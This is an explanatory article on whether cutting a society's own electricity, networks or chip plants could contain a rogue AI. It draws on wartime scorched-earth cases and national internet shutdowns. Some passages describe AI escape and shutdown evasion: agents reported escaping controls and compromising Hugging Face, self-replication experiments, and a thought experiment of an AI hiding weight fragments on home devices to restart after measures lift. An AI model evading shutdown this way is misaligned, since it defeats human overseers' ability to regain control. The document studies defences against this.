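# Shutting down our own infrastructure to slow a rogue AI: feasibility and human costs

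## What a self-inflicted shutdown is and what it would take from an AI

In a self-inflicted shutdown, a society cuts its own computing, electricity or networks to deny them to an adversary. AI safety researchers discuss it as a last resort against a rogue AI, one that acts outside anyone's control and against what its developers or users intended. Such an AI would run on the same data centres, power grids and cables that hospitals, banks and water companies use, so a government that cut them would hinder the AI but also harm its own population.

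Only a few people have worked through the idea in detail. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, examined switching off the global internet and disabling electronics with nuclear detonations in space. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, placed shutting down power and industrial production at the highest level of an escalating series of emergency responses. Both expect enormous damage from the measures they describe. Whether these measures would achieve anything depends first on what an AI needs to run.

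### What a running model needs

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. To run the model, a computer has to load the weights into the memory of suitable processors, which do the arithmetic that turns an input into an output and draw electricity for as long as they work. The model needs a network connection only to spread to other machines, coordinate with other copies of itself, or act on something beyond the computer it runs on.

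*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a disk from an ordinary electronics shop. Barnett also notes that a developer may use 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train a leading model, then run the finished model on a single cluster of a few GPUs. Far more places could therefore host a dangerous model than could produce one.

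Weaker models need even less hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open Chinese model that runs on two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models in the same family run on one older A100 chip for $1 to $2 an hour. The most capable models are harder to run because all their weights have to fit in the chips' memory for reasonable speed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights would fill about thirteen of them.

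To pursue a goal over hours or days, a model also needs software around it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: a control program that splits the goal into steps, a memory of what has happened so far, and connections to outside tools such as web browsers and databases. The model and this software together are called an agent, and a shutdown would affect two kinds of agent very differently. A self-hosted agent keeps the model's weights on its own machine. Other agents send every step of reasoning over the internet to a model on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can run from a laptop. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that a very active agent of this second kind might cost about $75 a day. It stops working when the company closes the account or the connection fails, while a self-hosted agent keeps running.

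### What each kind of cut removes

Most shutdowns take away processors, power or connections and leave the weights where they were.

| Cut | What the AI loses | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the program or closes an account | The copy running there, or its access to a provider's model | The weights, and any copy elsewhere |
| Power to one data centre | Every processor on the site, once backup supplies run out | Files on the site's disks, and copies at other sites |
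| Network connections | The means to spread, coordinate, or call a distant model | Self-hosted copies on machines that still have power |
| Grid power across a region | Processors without a supply of their own | Files on disks, and machines with generators, batteries or solar panels |
| Destruction of electronics | Unprotected processors and disks | Shielded machines and backups out of range |

A power cut wipes a computer's working memory but not its disk, so an agent would lose whatever it had not saved. When the electricity returns, the weights are still on the disk, and any program set to launch at start-up runs again.

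The internet is a large collection of separately owned networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws its announcements, outside traffic can no longer reach it, even though its cables and computers still work. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as website addresses, into numerical internet addresses. Without it, most people would find the internet useless, but a program that had stored the numerical addresses could still connect. An internet exchange point is a building where many networks connect and exchange traffic. Closing one pushes that traffic onto whatever other links the networks have.

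Vermeer thinks a global internet shutdown could hinder a rogue AI's spread and coordination, but doubts it would be fully effective because the network has so many alternative paths. Even a complete shutdown would leave isolated copies of the AI running, and each could still act on any equipment on its local network, which could be anything from unimportant devices to a factory.

Destroying electronics is the only approach in the table that could also remove the weights, but its results are the hardest to predict. A nuclear detonation high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out circuits. According to figures Vermeer cites, a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse's field tenfold, and large data centres may well be built this way. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without detonating a weapon.

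### Loss of control, containment and neutralisation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running with nobody in control of it, and getting control back would be "extremely costly" or could not be done at all. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others take seriously even the possibility of human extinction.

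*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an Axios article, described a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the definition, even an incident this alarming counts as loss of control only if regaining control of the agents is extremely costly or impossible.

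*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control differently. It describes AI systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people passively hand over control. The International AI Safety Report treats passive loss of control separately, as over-reliance on AI. The Report's wording is more useful for studying shutdowns because it includes the words "extremely costly". If a country could stop a rogue AI only by turning off its own electricity for a month, it would have a path back to control, perhaps even a clear one, but the situation would still plainly be loss of control.

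Gruetzemacher builds a response plan on that distinction. If regaining control is impossible, no response will help, so the useful work is prevention. If it is extremely costly, responders have two jobs, containment and neutralisation. Containment means stopping the AI from spreading or acting freely by targeting the infrastructure it depends on: data centres, networks, power, robots and factories. This can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can do little. Neutralisation means removing the contained AI so that it does not come back when services are restored.

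A shutdown slows a rogue AI but mostly fails to neutralise it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the measures while the threat remains puts everyone back where they started. In his thought experiment, the AI prepares for the shutdown by splitting its weights into pieces and hiding them on many people's home devices. It also leaves behind a small, simple program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their measures, the program gathers the pieces and restarts the AI. Gruetzemacher concedes that the revived system might be painfully slow. Nobody has seen an AI do this, and it would take considerable skill at breaking into devices, but even a slow revived system would defeat a shutdown that relied only on waiting.

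It is also hard to prove that every copy of the AI is gone. Barnett notes that ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many intermediate versions, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Governments could get around this by keeping the networks off indefinitely or by replacing the hardware, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

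### Known machines and unknown machines

How much of this matters in practice depends on where the AI is. A rogue AI might be on known machines in a few data centres, or spread over many machines that nobody has identified. No single verdict on "shutting down the AI" would be right for both cases.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call the first case relatively straightforward technically. They think it unclear whether a shutdown is feasible at all in the second case, where copies are on personal computers or on a botnet (a set of machines under someone else's remote control). All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, so they have no obvious motive for overstating the difficulty. In an interview with Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?*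 (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Vermeer similarly called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible.

Defenders currently have two advantages. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that a rogue version of a leading closed model would first have to get its weights out, or recreate them, and then find hardware that could run them.

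But the small remainder of the world's chips is still a very large number of machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how states could enforce AI agreements, finds that detecting hidden computing capacity becomes intractable as facilities get smaller. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring. The disagreement depends on how capable a model can be while still fitting on unmonitored hardware, and that limit rises as developers get more out of smaller models.

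Ten thousand agents on ten thousand unknown laptops still belong to the first case if they all do their reasoning on one company's servers, because the company can switch those servers off. An AI on known machines moves into the second case once it copies itself to unknown ones, and researchers have begun to test this kind of copying in replication experiments. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a capable system gets loose when it still depends on computers that people can identify. During that window, the first and easier case still applies.

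### When an off switch works

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki address the common reply that computers are machines and people can turn them off. They agree that this often works, but only when people identify the danger in time, the danger is confined to components they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. The paper is a conceptual analysis and gives no estimate of how often these conditions would hold, but it is a good guide to where a shutdown could fail.

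The first condition doesn't require responders to understand a problem before acting on it. Automatic limits can halt a system on a warning sign alone. But the halt may come after other people or programs have acted on the AI's output, and by then stopping the AI prevents further harm but doesn't undo earlier harm.

The second condition holds for an AI on known machines and fails, more or less by definition, for one on unknown machines. A society that doesn't know where the AI is running could try shutting down everything it might be using. Gruetzemacher accepts this and thinks such indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, even likely. The case for a shutdown then depends entirely on the third condition, since the shutdown now reaches every hospital and pumping station that shares the grid or the network.

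Even a narrow shutdown can fail to meet the third condition. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still find it very hard to do so, because it no longer has another way of doing the work. Independent backup systems and staff who remember the manual procedure make a shutdown less disruptive, so someone is more likely to order one.

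We therefore need evidence from real shutdowns on four questions. How quickly could people carry one out, compared with how quickly an AI could copy itself? How complete would it be, given that a handful of surviving copies might be enough for the AI to start again? How long could a society keep it up, given that neutralising the AI may take far longer than carrying out the shutdown? How many people would die, and how much money would it cost?

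## Armies and governments that ruined their own land to slow an invader

Some of the oldest evidence on these questions comes from war. In a scorched-earth strategy, an army or government destroys food, shelter, bridges or factories so that an enemy cannot use them. Attackers have often done this to other people's land, but in the four cases below defenders did it to their own, which is closer to shutting down our own infrastructure.

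Modern law still permits this in some cases. The 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions forbid destroying crops, drinking water and other things civilians need to survive, but exempt a state that is defending territory it controls against invasion and has an overriding military need.

| Case | What the defenders ruined | Time gained | Who died of it | What they did with the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
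| Russia, 1812 | Food, fodder and shelter on the invasion route, and perhaps Moscow | Hard to separate out; the invasion collapsed within six months | An unknown number of civilians and wounded soldiers | Rebuilt the army |
| Belgium, 1914 | Farmland and villages beside the river Yser | Four years | Few civilians, as far as anyone knows | Held the line with French and British help |
| China, 1938 | Dikes of the Yellow River | Between almost nothing and about four months | Probably 400,000 to 900,000 people, nearly all Chinese civilians | Moved the government inland |
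| Soviet Union, 1941 | The Dnieper dam, railways, stores and factories | About six weeks at the dam | A few thousand to 100,000 in the dam flood | Moved factories east |

### Russia in 1812 and Belgium in 1914

Napoleon's army crossed the Neman river into the Russian Empire on 24 June 1812 and reached Moscow on 14 September. It carried some supplies but also counted on taking food and fodder from the land it marched through, as European armies had done for centuries. The Russians removed or burned much of this as they retreated. Most of Moscow's remaining inhabitants left with the Russian troops, and over the next four days a fire destroyed 6,496 of the city's 9,151 residential buildings. Historians have often blamed the military governor, Count Fyodor Rostopchin, for organising the fire, but they still disagree about how much of it was deliberate.

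Most of the French losses came before the famous fire in Moscow. Charles Joseph Minard, a French engineer who charted the campaign in 1869, put 422,000 men at the Neman, 100,000 at Moscow and 10,000 at the end of the retreat. Some of the 322,000 missing at Moscow were in garrisons and detachments along the route. The army lost the rest to hunger, disease, desertion and battle as it crossed stripped countryside too far from its depots for its wagons to keep up.

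Napoleon waited in Moscow about five weeks for a peace offer that never came. Meanwhile the Russian commander, Mikhail Kutuzov, rebuilt his army at a camp south of the city. Nobody has a reliable count of the Russian peasants who died of hunger and cold, or of the wounded soldiers who burned in Moscow because the retreating Russian army could not move them.

The Belgian case was much smaller. By mid-October 1914 the German army had driven some 52,000 Belgian troops back to the Yser, a river near the French border. Much of the land there is polder, reclaimed from the sea and kept dry by dikes and sluices. Army engineers, helped by a local boatman named Hendrik Geeraert, opened sluices at Nieuwpoort to let the tide flood the fields. The German attack had stopped by the end of the month, and the front there barely moved until 1918.

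The water rose with each tide, slowly enough for most people to escape. Most of those who died in those weeks were soldiers, and the battle as a whole killed 3,500 Belgian troops. The damage to the land was more severe, and at Keiem, a village in the flooded zone, only three houses still stood at the end of the war, all of them damaged.

Of the four cases, the Belgian flooding gave the defenders the most benefit for the least damage. Much of that was due to the sluices, which let the Belgians choose where the water went and shut it off again. They also knew which side of the water the Germans were on.

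### The Yellow River in 1938

In the spring of 1938 Japanese armies were advancing west towards Zhengzhou, a junction on the railway south to Wuhan. China's Nationalist government had moved to Wuhan after losing its capital, Nanjing. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, approved a plan to break the dikes of the Yellow River and flood the invaders' route. Muscolino, in *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*, calls this a product of utter desperation, since the leaders expected Wuhan to fall within days and thought China's whole war effort might collapse with it. Despite the urgency, breaching the dikes took five days. Soldiers started on 4 June, failed twice with explosives, and dug through at Huayuankou on 9 June, with the Japanese less than 50 kilometres away.

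Historians disagree about what the flood achieved. It blocked the Japanese army's path and kept it from taking Zhengzhou for the time being, and some of the scholars Muscolino cites think it postponed the fall of Wuhan by several months. Steven Dutch, a retired professor of natural sciences, thinks the flood barely delayed the Japanese, as he writes in *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*. They went up the Yangtze instead and took Wuhan in October. Dutch adds that the floodwater may have helped them nearly as much as it helped the Chinese, because it protected their flank while they regrouped.

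How much time the flood gained the Nationalists depends on when Wuhan would have fallen without it. They gained more than four months if the city really was days from falling in June, but very little if the Japanese would have needed until autumn anyway. Muscolino and Dutch do agree that the government withdrew to Chongqing, far up the Yangtze, and went on fighting from there.

The death toll is just as uncertain. Muscolino uses a relief survey published in 1948, which gives 893,303 dead and 3.9 million displaced in three provinces. Dutch uses official figures reprinted by the historian Diana Lary, which total 844,000 dead. Two Chinese researchers, Wang Zhibin in 1986 and Bi Chunfu in 1995, put the toll at only 400,000 to 500,000. Critics of the 1948 survey point out that its compilers did not explain how they counted and had to approximate the figure for Anhui, the province with the most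 deaths. World's Water's *China floods Yellow River to defend from Japan* gives the widest range, from "tens of thousands" to a million.

The low end of that range makes sense if it counts only drownings, which researchers have put at 30,000 to 89,000. Most of the others died later, of hunger and disease. The flood came at harvest time, buried fields under silt and left people without clean water. In late June and early July, newspapers quoted by Dutch still called a high death toll doubtful, so an early count would have missed most of the deaths.

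Dutch also checked the official figures against an engineering method for estimating deaths when a dam fails. Under that method, about 15 per cent of an unwarned population die in a flood of medium severity and 1 per cent in a mild one. The recorded county death rates in Henan and Jiangsu, which range from under 1 per cent to 25 per cent, fit these estimates reasonably well, so the official total is at least possible.

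Almost nobody downstream was warned. The Nationalists kept the plan secret because they feared the Japanese would advance faster if they heard of it. According to The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023), commanders wrote beforehand that the sacrifice would be great but that "the pain must be endured". Lary doubts that they had thought about how far the water would go. Afterwards the government blamed Japanese bombs and staged a film of the supposed attack.

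The river flooded the plain for nine years, until workers closed the gap in 1947. The repairs employed up to 350,000 people at a time. The Japanese never regained control of the flooded region, but the Nationalists didn't really keep it either, because resentment there made it a good recruiting ground for the Communists. The Song dynasty had also broken the river's dikes against an invading army, in 1128. That may have blocked the invasion, Dutch writes, but the river moved so far south that the Song lost a large tract of land to the invaders.

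### The Soviet retreat in 1941

Soviet leaders tried to move what they could before they wrecked the rest. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Stalin told retreating forces to leave the enemy no engine, grain or fuel. Meanwhile, railway crews carried whole factories east to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. By the official Soviet count, they moved 1,523 industrial enterprises between July and November. Many were making weapons again by 1942, beyond the reach of German ground forces.

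On 18 August, Soviet troops blew a hole in Zaporizhzhia's 760-metre-long Dnieper dam, which powered much of the region's industry. The demolition stopped the power station and denied the Germans a crossing. It also sent a wave over villages downstream and Red Army soldiers still near the river. There is no official death toll. Estimates range from a few thousand to 100,000, and 20,000 is a common figure.

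The Germans did not take the whole city until early October. In those roughly six weeks, workers dismantled its steel and machine plants and loaded them onto trains. Destroying the dam explains only part of the delay, because the river was a serious obstacle anyway and Soviet troops were defending the far bank.

The harm to the people who stayed behind is even harder to isolate, because they lost food stocks, electricity and work to the Soviet retreat and then lived under an occupier that deliberately starved cities. It is fairly clear that the factories mattered more than the dam, and that saving them took trains, somewhere to send them and several months of work.

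### What made the delay useful, and how an AI differs

Destroying supplies works best against an invader that lives off the land. Muscolino's book on the Yellow River disaster describes war as a flow of energy through armies, societies and landscapes. In Napoleon's army, every 100,000 men and their horses needed hundreds of tonnes of food and fodder a day. A rogue AI looks even more exposed, because it brings no chips or generators with it and everything it runs on belongs to somebody in the territory it has entered.

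But a rogue AI needs far less to keep going than an army does. A large army cannot stay in a district once peasants have carried off nine tenths of the grain. If a government switched off nine tenths of a country's AI chips, however, the rest could still run a great many copies of a model that fits on a dozen or so. Hunger also does permanent damage to an army by killing its horses, whereas a model's weights survive on a disk until the power returns. Cutting off computing power would hurt an AI most if its plans required a lot of it at once. Training a more capable successor, for instance, might take thousands of chips for months.

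The second weakness was long supply lines. The French depots were hundreds of kilometres from Moscow. The nearest equivalent for an AI is an agent's link to a model on a company's servers. The company can cut that link without ruining anything else, but a self-hosted copy doesn't depend on one. Internet traffic can also go round a blocked route, as the Japanese did when they switched from the railway to the Yangtze.

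All four defenders could ruin one place because they had another to retreat to: the Russian interior, Chongqing, the Urals, or the strip of Belgium behind the Yser. An AI that has spread across a country's computers is already on both sides of any line the government might draw. A refuge would have to consist of things people had kept separate beforehand, such as hospitals able to work on paper, water pumps with manual controls, or computers that had never been connected to the infected networks. Nobody could improvise much of this during the emergency. The Soviet evacuation is the most hopeful precedent, but it took months even with the full power of the state behind it.

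The defending side also has to get stronger during the delay. Kutuzov gathered recruits, the Soviet factories went back into production, and Belgium had allies beside it. Against an AI, engineers would have to use the delay to find surviving copies and repair the flaws it had used to break into machines. They would need computers, electricity and a way to talk to each other, so a shutdown broad enough to stop the AI could stop them as well.

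Before the Nationalists flooded the Yellow River, they kept the plan secret from the Japanese by not warning the people downstream, and many died as a result. A government planning a shutdown would face a similar choice. Warning hospitals and water companies a day ahead would save lives, but an AI reading their email would learn of the plan at the same time. Whether the deaths caused by secrecy could ever be justified depends on how bad the alternative is.

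### The proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip plants

The closest modern plan concerns computing hardware. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States prepare to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that conquest would bring China an economic crisis rather than a gain. To make the threat credible, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once someone confirmed an invasion. They also proposed plans to evacuate the engineers, and perhaps aiming missiles at chip plants in mainland China. Their precedent was Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its own iron mines if Germany attacked.

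The article appeared in a US Army War College journal and, according to Fortune (2023), became the college's most-downloaded paper of the following two years. McKinney and Harris admit that their plan would destroy vital infrastructure at great economic cost and means accepting that China can probably take Taiwan, but they argue that a war between the United States and China would cost far more.

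Critics doubt that threatening to destroy TSMC would deter China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before Taiwan made chips. Cliff (2022), in the War College podcast *Broken Nest*, compares the loss of TSMC with the trade that China would probably lose in a war anyway. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 per cent of its economy. Cliff still sees some value in anything that adds to China's losses from an attack. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects on practical grounds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles.

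The people who would have to live with the damage have also objected. In October 2022 Taiwan's security chief denied reports of a plan to evacuate engineers and destroy the plants, Taiwan News reported. It also reported that the following May, after an American congressman talked of blowing up TSMC, the defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility. An automatic trigger would bypass that reluctance, but it would also remove the last chance to notice a false alarm.

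Stopping TSMC's plants may not require explosives. The company depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that this dependence makes seizing the plants self-defeating. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point about American tools and maintenance. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a commentary on a Taiwanese news portal, says Taiwan's economics ministry expects interrupted supplies and unstable electricity to stop the plants quickly. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, a Bloomberg story from 2024, cites unnamed people who say both companies can remotely disable the most advanced machines.

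That is far more precise than flooding a province, and it is possible because the machines are few and their owners know where each one is. It would do little against a rogue AI in the short run. The Taiwan plan is a threat that succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out, while a shutdown has to work after the AI is already loose. Wrecking the factories would limit how many new chips an AI could get over the next few years, but the chips in existing data centres would keep running without TSMC or ASML.

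## National internet shutdowns since Egypt in 2011

Governments have much more experience shutting down networks than destroying factories. Since 2011, dozens have cut their citizens' internet access, usually to hinder protests, and a few have taken nearly a whole country offline. Engineers abroad recorded many of these shutdowns minute by minute, so there is good evidence of how quickly a state can act and how much traffic still gets through. Iran and Russia have also said they were keeping a foreign attacker from using the network, which is closer to the purpose of a shutdown against an AI.

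| Shutdown | Time to take hold | What remained | What kept running | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Most routes within 20 minutes | About 6 per cent of routes | Landlines, and one provider for nearly four days | Five days |
| Iran, November 2019 | About a day | About 5 per cent of normal connectivity | Parts of the domestic network | About six days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Several days | About 10 per cent of international traffic | Selected domestic services | About two weeks |
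| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Some hours | About 1 per cent of normal connectivity | Radios and a few satellite links | Two days |
| Iran, January 2026 | Just over two hours | 2 or 3 per cent of reachable machines | Very little at first | 10 to 20 days, depending on what counts as the end |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | About a day | About 1 per cent of normal connectivity | The domestic network, and approved users' access | 88 days |
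| Russia, since May 2025 | Varies by district | Most fixed-line traffic | Wi-Fi, voice calls and approved websites | Hours to weeks at a time, continuing in autumn 2026 |

### Egypt in 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011, and two days later the government ordered Egypt's internet providers to disconnect. In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed that night from public archives of BGP announcements. At 20:00 GMT the rest of the world could see 2,928 routes into Egypt, each covering a block of internet addresses. Providers withdrew 236 of them over the next two hours or so. From 22:12, just after midnight in Cairo, about 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 were left.

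The American monitoring company Renesys reported the cut the same night. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011) named four big providers that had gone offline: Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed unaffected. In a later update, Cowie wrote that the staggered route withdrawals looked as if people had received phone calls one after another. Dainotti and colleagues are more careful, noting that routing records don't show when anyone made a decision.

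Egypt's 2011 shutdown was fast because few companies had to obey. Most or all of the undersea cables led to one building in Cairo, the Ramses Exchange, which housed the state-controlled telephone company's main connections and the region's largest internet exchange point. An analyst quoted in Network Computing's *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* said the regulator also had strong control over the companies it licensed.

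One provider, Noor Group, kept all 83 of its routes online. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, which may be why the government spared it. Noor also went offline on the evening of 31 January, and Eubanks (2011) told other network engineers in *Connectivity status for Egypt* that the stock exchange seemed to have gone offline too.

Landlines still worked, so some Egyptians used old modems to dial internet providers abroad. FDN, a small French non-profit provider, opened a number for them. Google and Twitter set up phone lines where callers could leave voice messages to be posted online. These workarounds were good enough for short messages, but at a modem's 56 kilobits a second, a terabyte of model weights would take about four and a half years to send.

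The routes came back on 2 February, starting at 09:29 GMT, and within about half an hour traffic looked normal again.

Dainotti and colleagues also measured the shutdown's effect on malicious software, using a "network telescope", a large block of unused internet addresses at the University of California San Diego. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from attacks, infected machines or errors. Many Egyptian computers carried Conficker, a worm that searches for new computers to infect without needing instructions. Some of its scanning continued throughout the shutdown, because a few routes survived and some networks could still send data out but not receive replies.

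Egyptian machines in a botnet, by contrast, apparently missed the start of its large worldwide scan on 31 January because they could not receive orders. They joined in once the country reconnected. The shutdown did not remove the worm or the botnet's software from any computer. An AI agent that relies on a remote model would probably behave like the botnet, and a self-hosted one like the worm.

### The protests spread anyway

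If the aim was to stop the protests, the shutdown failed, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that it helped the protesters. Until 28 January the crowds in Cairo had mostly stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the day after the government shut down the internet and mobile phones, protests broke out all over the city, and by 6 p.m. the police were overwhelmed and the army had to replace them.

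Hassanpour explains this with a model of a social network in which each person joins a protest once enough of their neighbours have joined. A few people need no encouragement, and they start the protest. Slee (2011), in early notes on the argument, considered it a version of a familiar kind of cascade model. The argument is that people who lose their usual sources of news rely more on those nearby, so unrest can grow in many places at once instead of gathering in one square.

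The timing makes it hard to prove that the shutdown caused the protests to spread. They had already been building for three days, and 28 January was a Friday, for which organisers had called marches after midday prayers. Those marches would have started from mosques across Cairo with or without a phone signal. The evidence that the shutdown didn't prevent the spread is fairly strong, but the evidence that it caused the spread is much weaker.

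On either reading, a government trying to contain an AI would have a problem. It would need people to stay calm and follow instructions just after it had cut off the channels most of them rely on for instructions.

### Iran's change of method

Iran has built its network in a way that makes shutdowns easier. A state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), carries most international traffic, and a research institute runs a smaller second gateway. Both connect to the National Information Network, a domestic system of Iranian websites, banks and messaging services that can work without the rest of the internet.

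In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran's authorities relied heavily on withdrawing routes, as Egypt had. The methods differed between providers, and it took about a day to cut most of the traffic. In 2022 the authorities mostly switched off mobile networks at night and left fixed lines on, which limited the damage to business. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) puts those curfews at roughly 100 hours in total.

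The authorities now leave the routes in place. TIC's routers still announce that they can deliver traffic to Iranian addresses, but they discard the traffic they receive. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iran's address blocks visible in the world's routing tables fell from 85 to 55 per cent in the 2019 shutdown. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns it stayed between 80 and 88 per cent, so anyone who looked only at BGP would have thought that Iran was still online.

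Iran shut down the internet during protests again on 8 January 2026, and the timing is better documented than for its other shutdowns. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 GMT and had almost stopped by 18:45. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give favoured users wider access. According to Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, the number of Iranian machines visible from outside fell by 98 per cent. Connections started to return in late January, but traffic recovered to only about a quarter of its earlier level, and people could reach only services on an approved list.

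A longer shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. This time the domestic network stayed on. Filter.watch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes how the authorities kept local services running and gave selected users access to the outside world. The rest of the population had almost none until 26 May. When TIC lifted the block, connections came back in a single coordinated step, but access was only partly restored. Cloudflare (2026), which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Iranian traffic return to 40 per cent of its earlier level. Filter.watch (2026) put it at about 60 per cent two days later, while some other monitors reported 86 per cent.

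Part of that disagreement is about what to measure. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that after each restoration, internet scans seemed to show 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the January shutdown. Nearly all the extra machines were false, because equipment at the national gateway was sending replies for addresses where no computer existed. A government checking whether its own shutdown had worked could make similar mistakes in either direction, by trusting routing tables that still looked healthy or by counting machines that weren't there.

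Even at its deepest, the shutdown left around 10,000 machines visible. Some belonged to the mobile networks and the state's backbone. Others had never been behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, a company that delivers web content, was reachable almost entirely through servers abroad. The video company SabaIdea had a few address blocks routed through a British-based network with customers in many countries, and TIC could not have blocked those addresses without disrupting the other customers. Some Iranians also got online through Starlink satellites.

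Cutting connectivity to 1 per cent of normal is almost as effective as a total shutdown for controlling a crowd, but an AI might need only one working link to pass on instructions. It could also have kept spreading between Iranian computers, because for most of those 88 days the authorities blocked traffic at the border but kept the domestic network running.

Iran's government justified its wartime shutdown in June 2025 as a defence against Israeli cyberattacks, and New Lines Magazine describes the public explanation as keeping the enemy from using Iranian internet infrastructure. It is hard to tell from outside whether the shutdown prevented any attacks. As the restrictions tightened that month, hackers still damaged Bank Sepah's systems and took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Anyone already inside an Iranian network, or with a satellite connection,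 could get around the block.

### Afghanistan in September 2025

Afghanistan shows how little warning a population may get. In mid-September 2025 the Taliban cut fibre-optic internet in several northern provinces, saying they wanted to prevent immorality. On 29 September they extended the cut to the whole country, which has about 43 million people. NetBlocks, a monitoring group in London, watched networks go down in stages over the day until connectivity was about 1 per cent of normal.

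Most phone calls also failed, because mobile masts send their traffic over the same fibre. Banks could not operate normally, airlines cancelled flights at Kabul, and United Nations staff fell back on radios and a few satellite links while still helping survivors of an earthquake that had struck a month earlier. Service returned on 1 October. Taliban officials denied there had been a ban and blamed worn-out cables. They never explained the quick reversal, but it is reasonable to suspect the government found that it needed the network too.

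### Russia's mobile shutdowns against drones

Russia is the closest precedent because its government says it is cutting off civilian connections to stop machines from using them. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukrainian agents launched small drones near air bases deep inside Russia. Operators thousands of kilometres away in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks, and an open-source autopilot compensated for the signal delay. The attack damaged long-range bombers.

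Russian regions had already begun switching off mobile internet that May. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) reports 655 shutdowns in June. By December, Kolomychenko (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the current average at 2,000 a month, more than the rest of the world had in all of 2024. A Russian monitoring project cited by Kohanets, in *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says*, counted 11,903 from May to 29 December, or about 1,500 a month. It isn't obvious what should count as one shutdown when operators cut off different districts at different times, so the totals are best taken as a rough indication of scale.

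Russia's shutdowns are partial by design and mainly affect mobile internet, which OSW, a Polish research centre, estimates carries 50 to 70 per cent of the country's data traffic. Voice calls, home connections and Wi-Fi usually keep working. Since 2025, services on a government-approved list, including banks, shops and state websites, have also stayed available on mobile phones during shutdowns. In early 2026, restrictions in Moscow and St Petersburg lasted almost three weeks and could vary from street to street, according to ISDP (2026), a Stockholm think tank.

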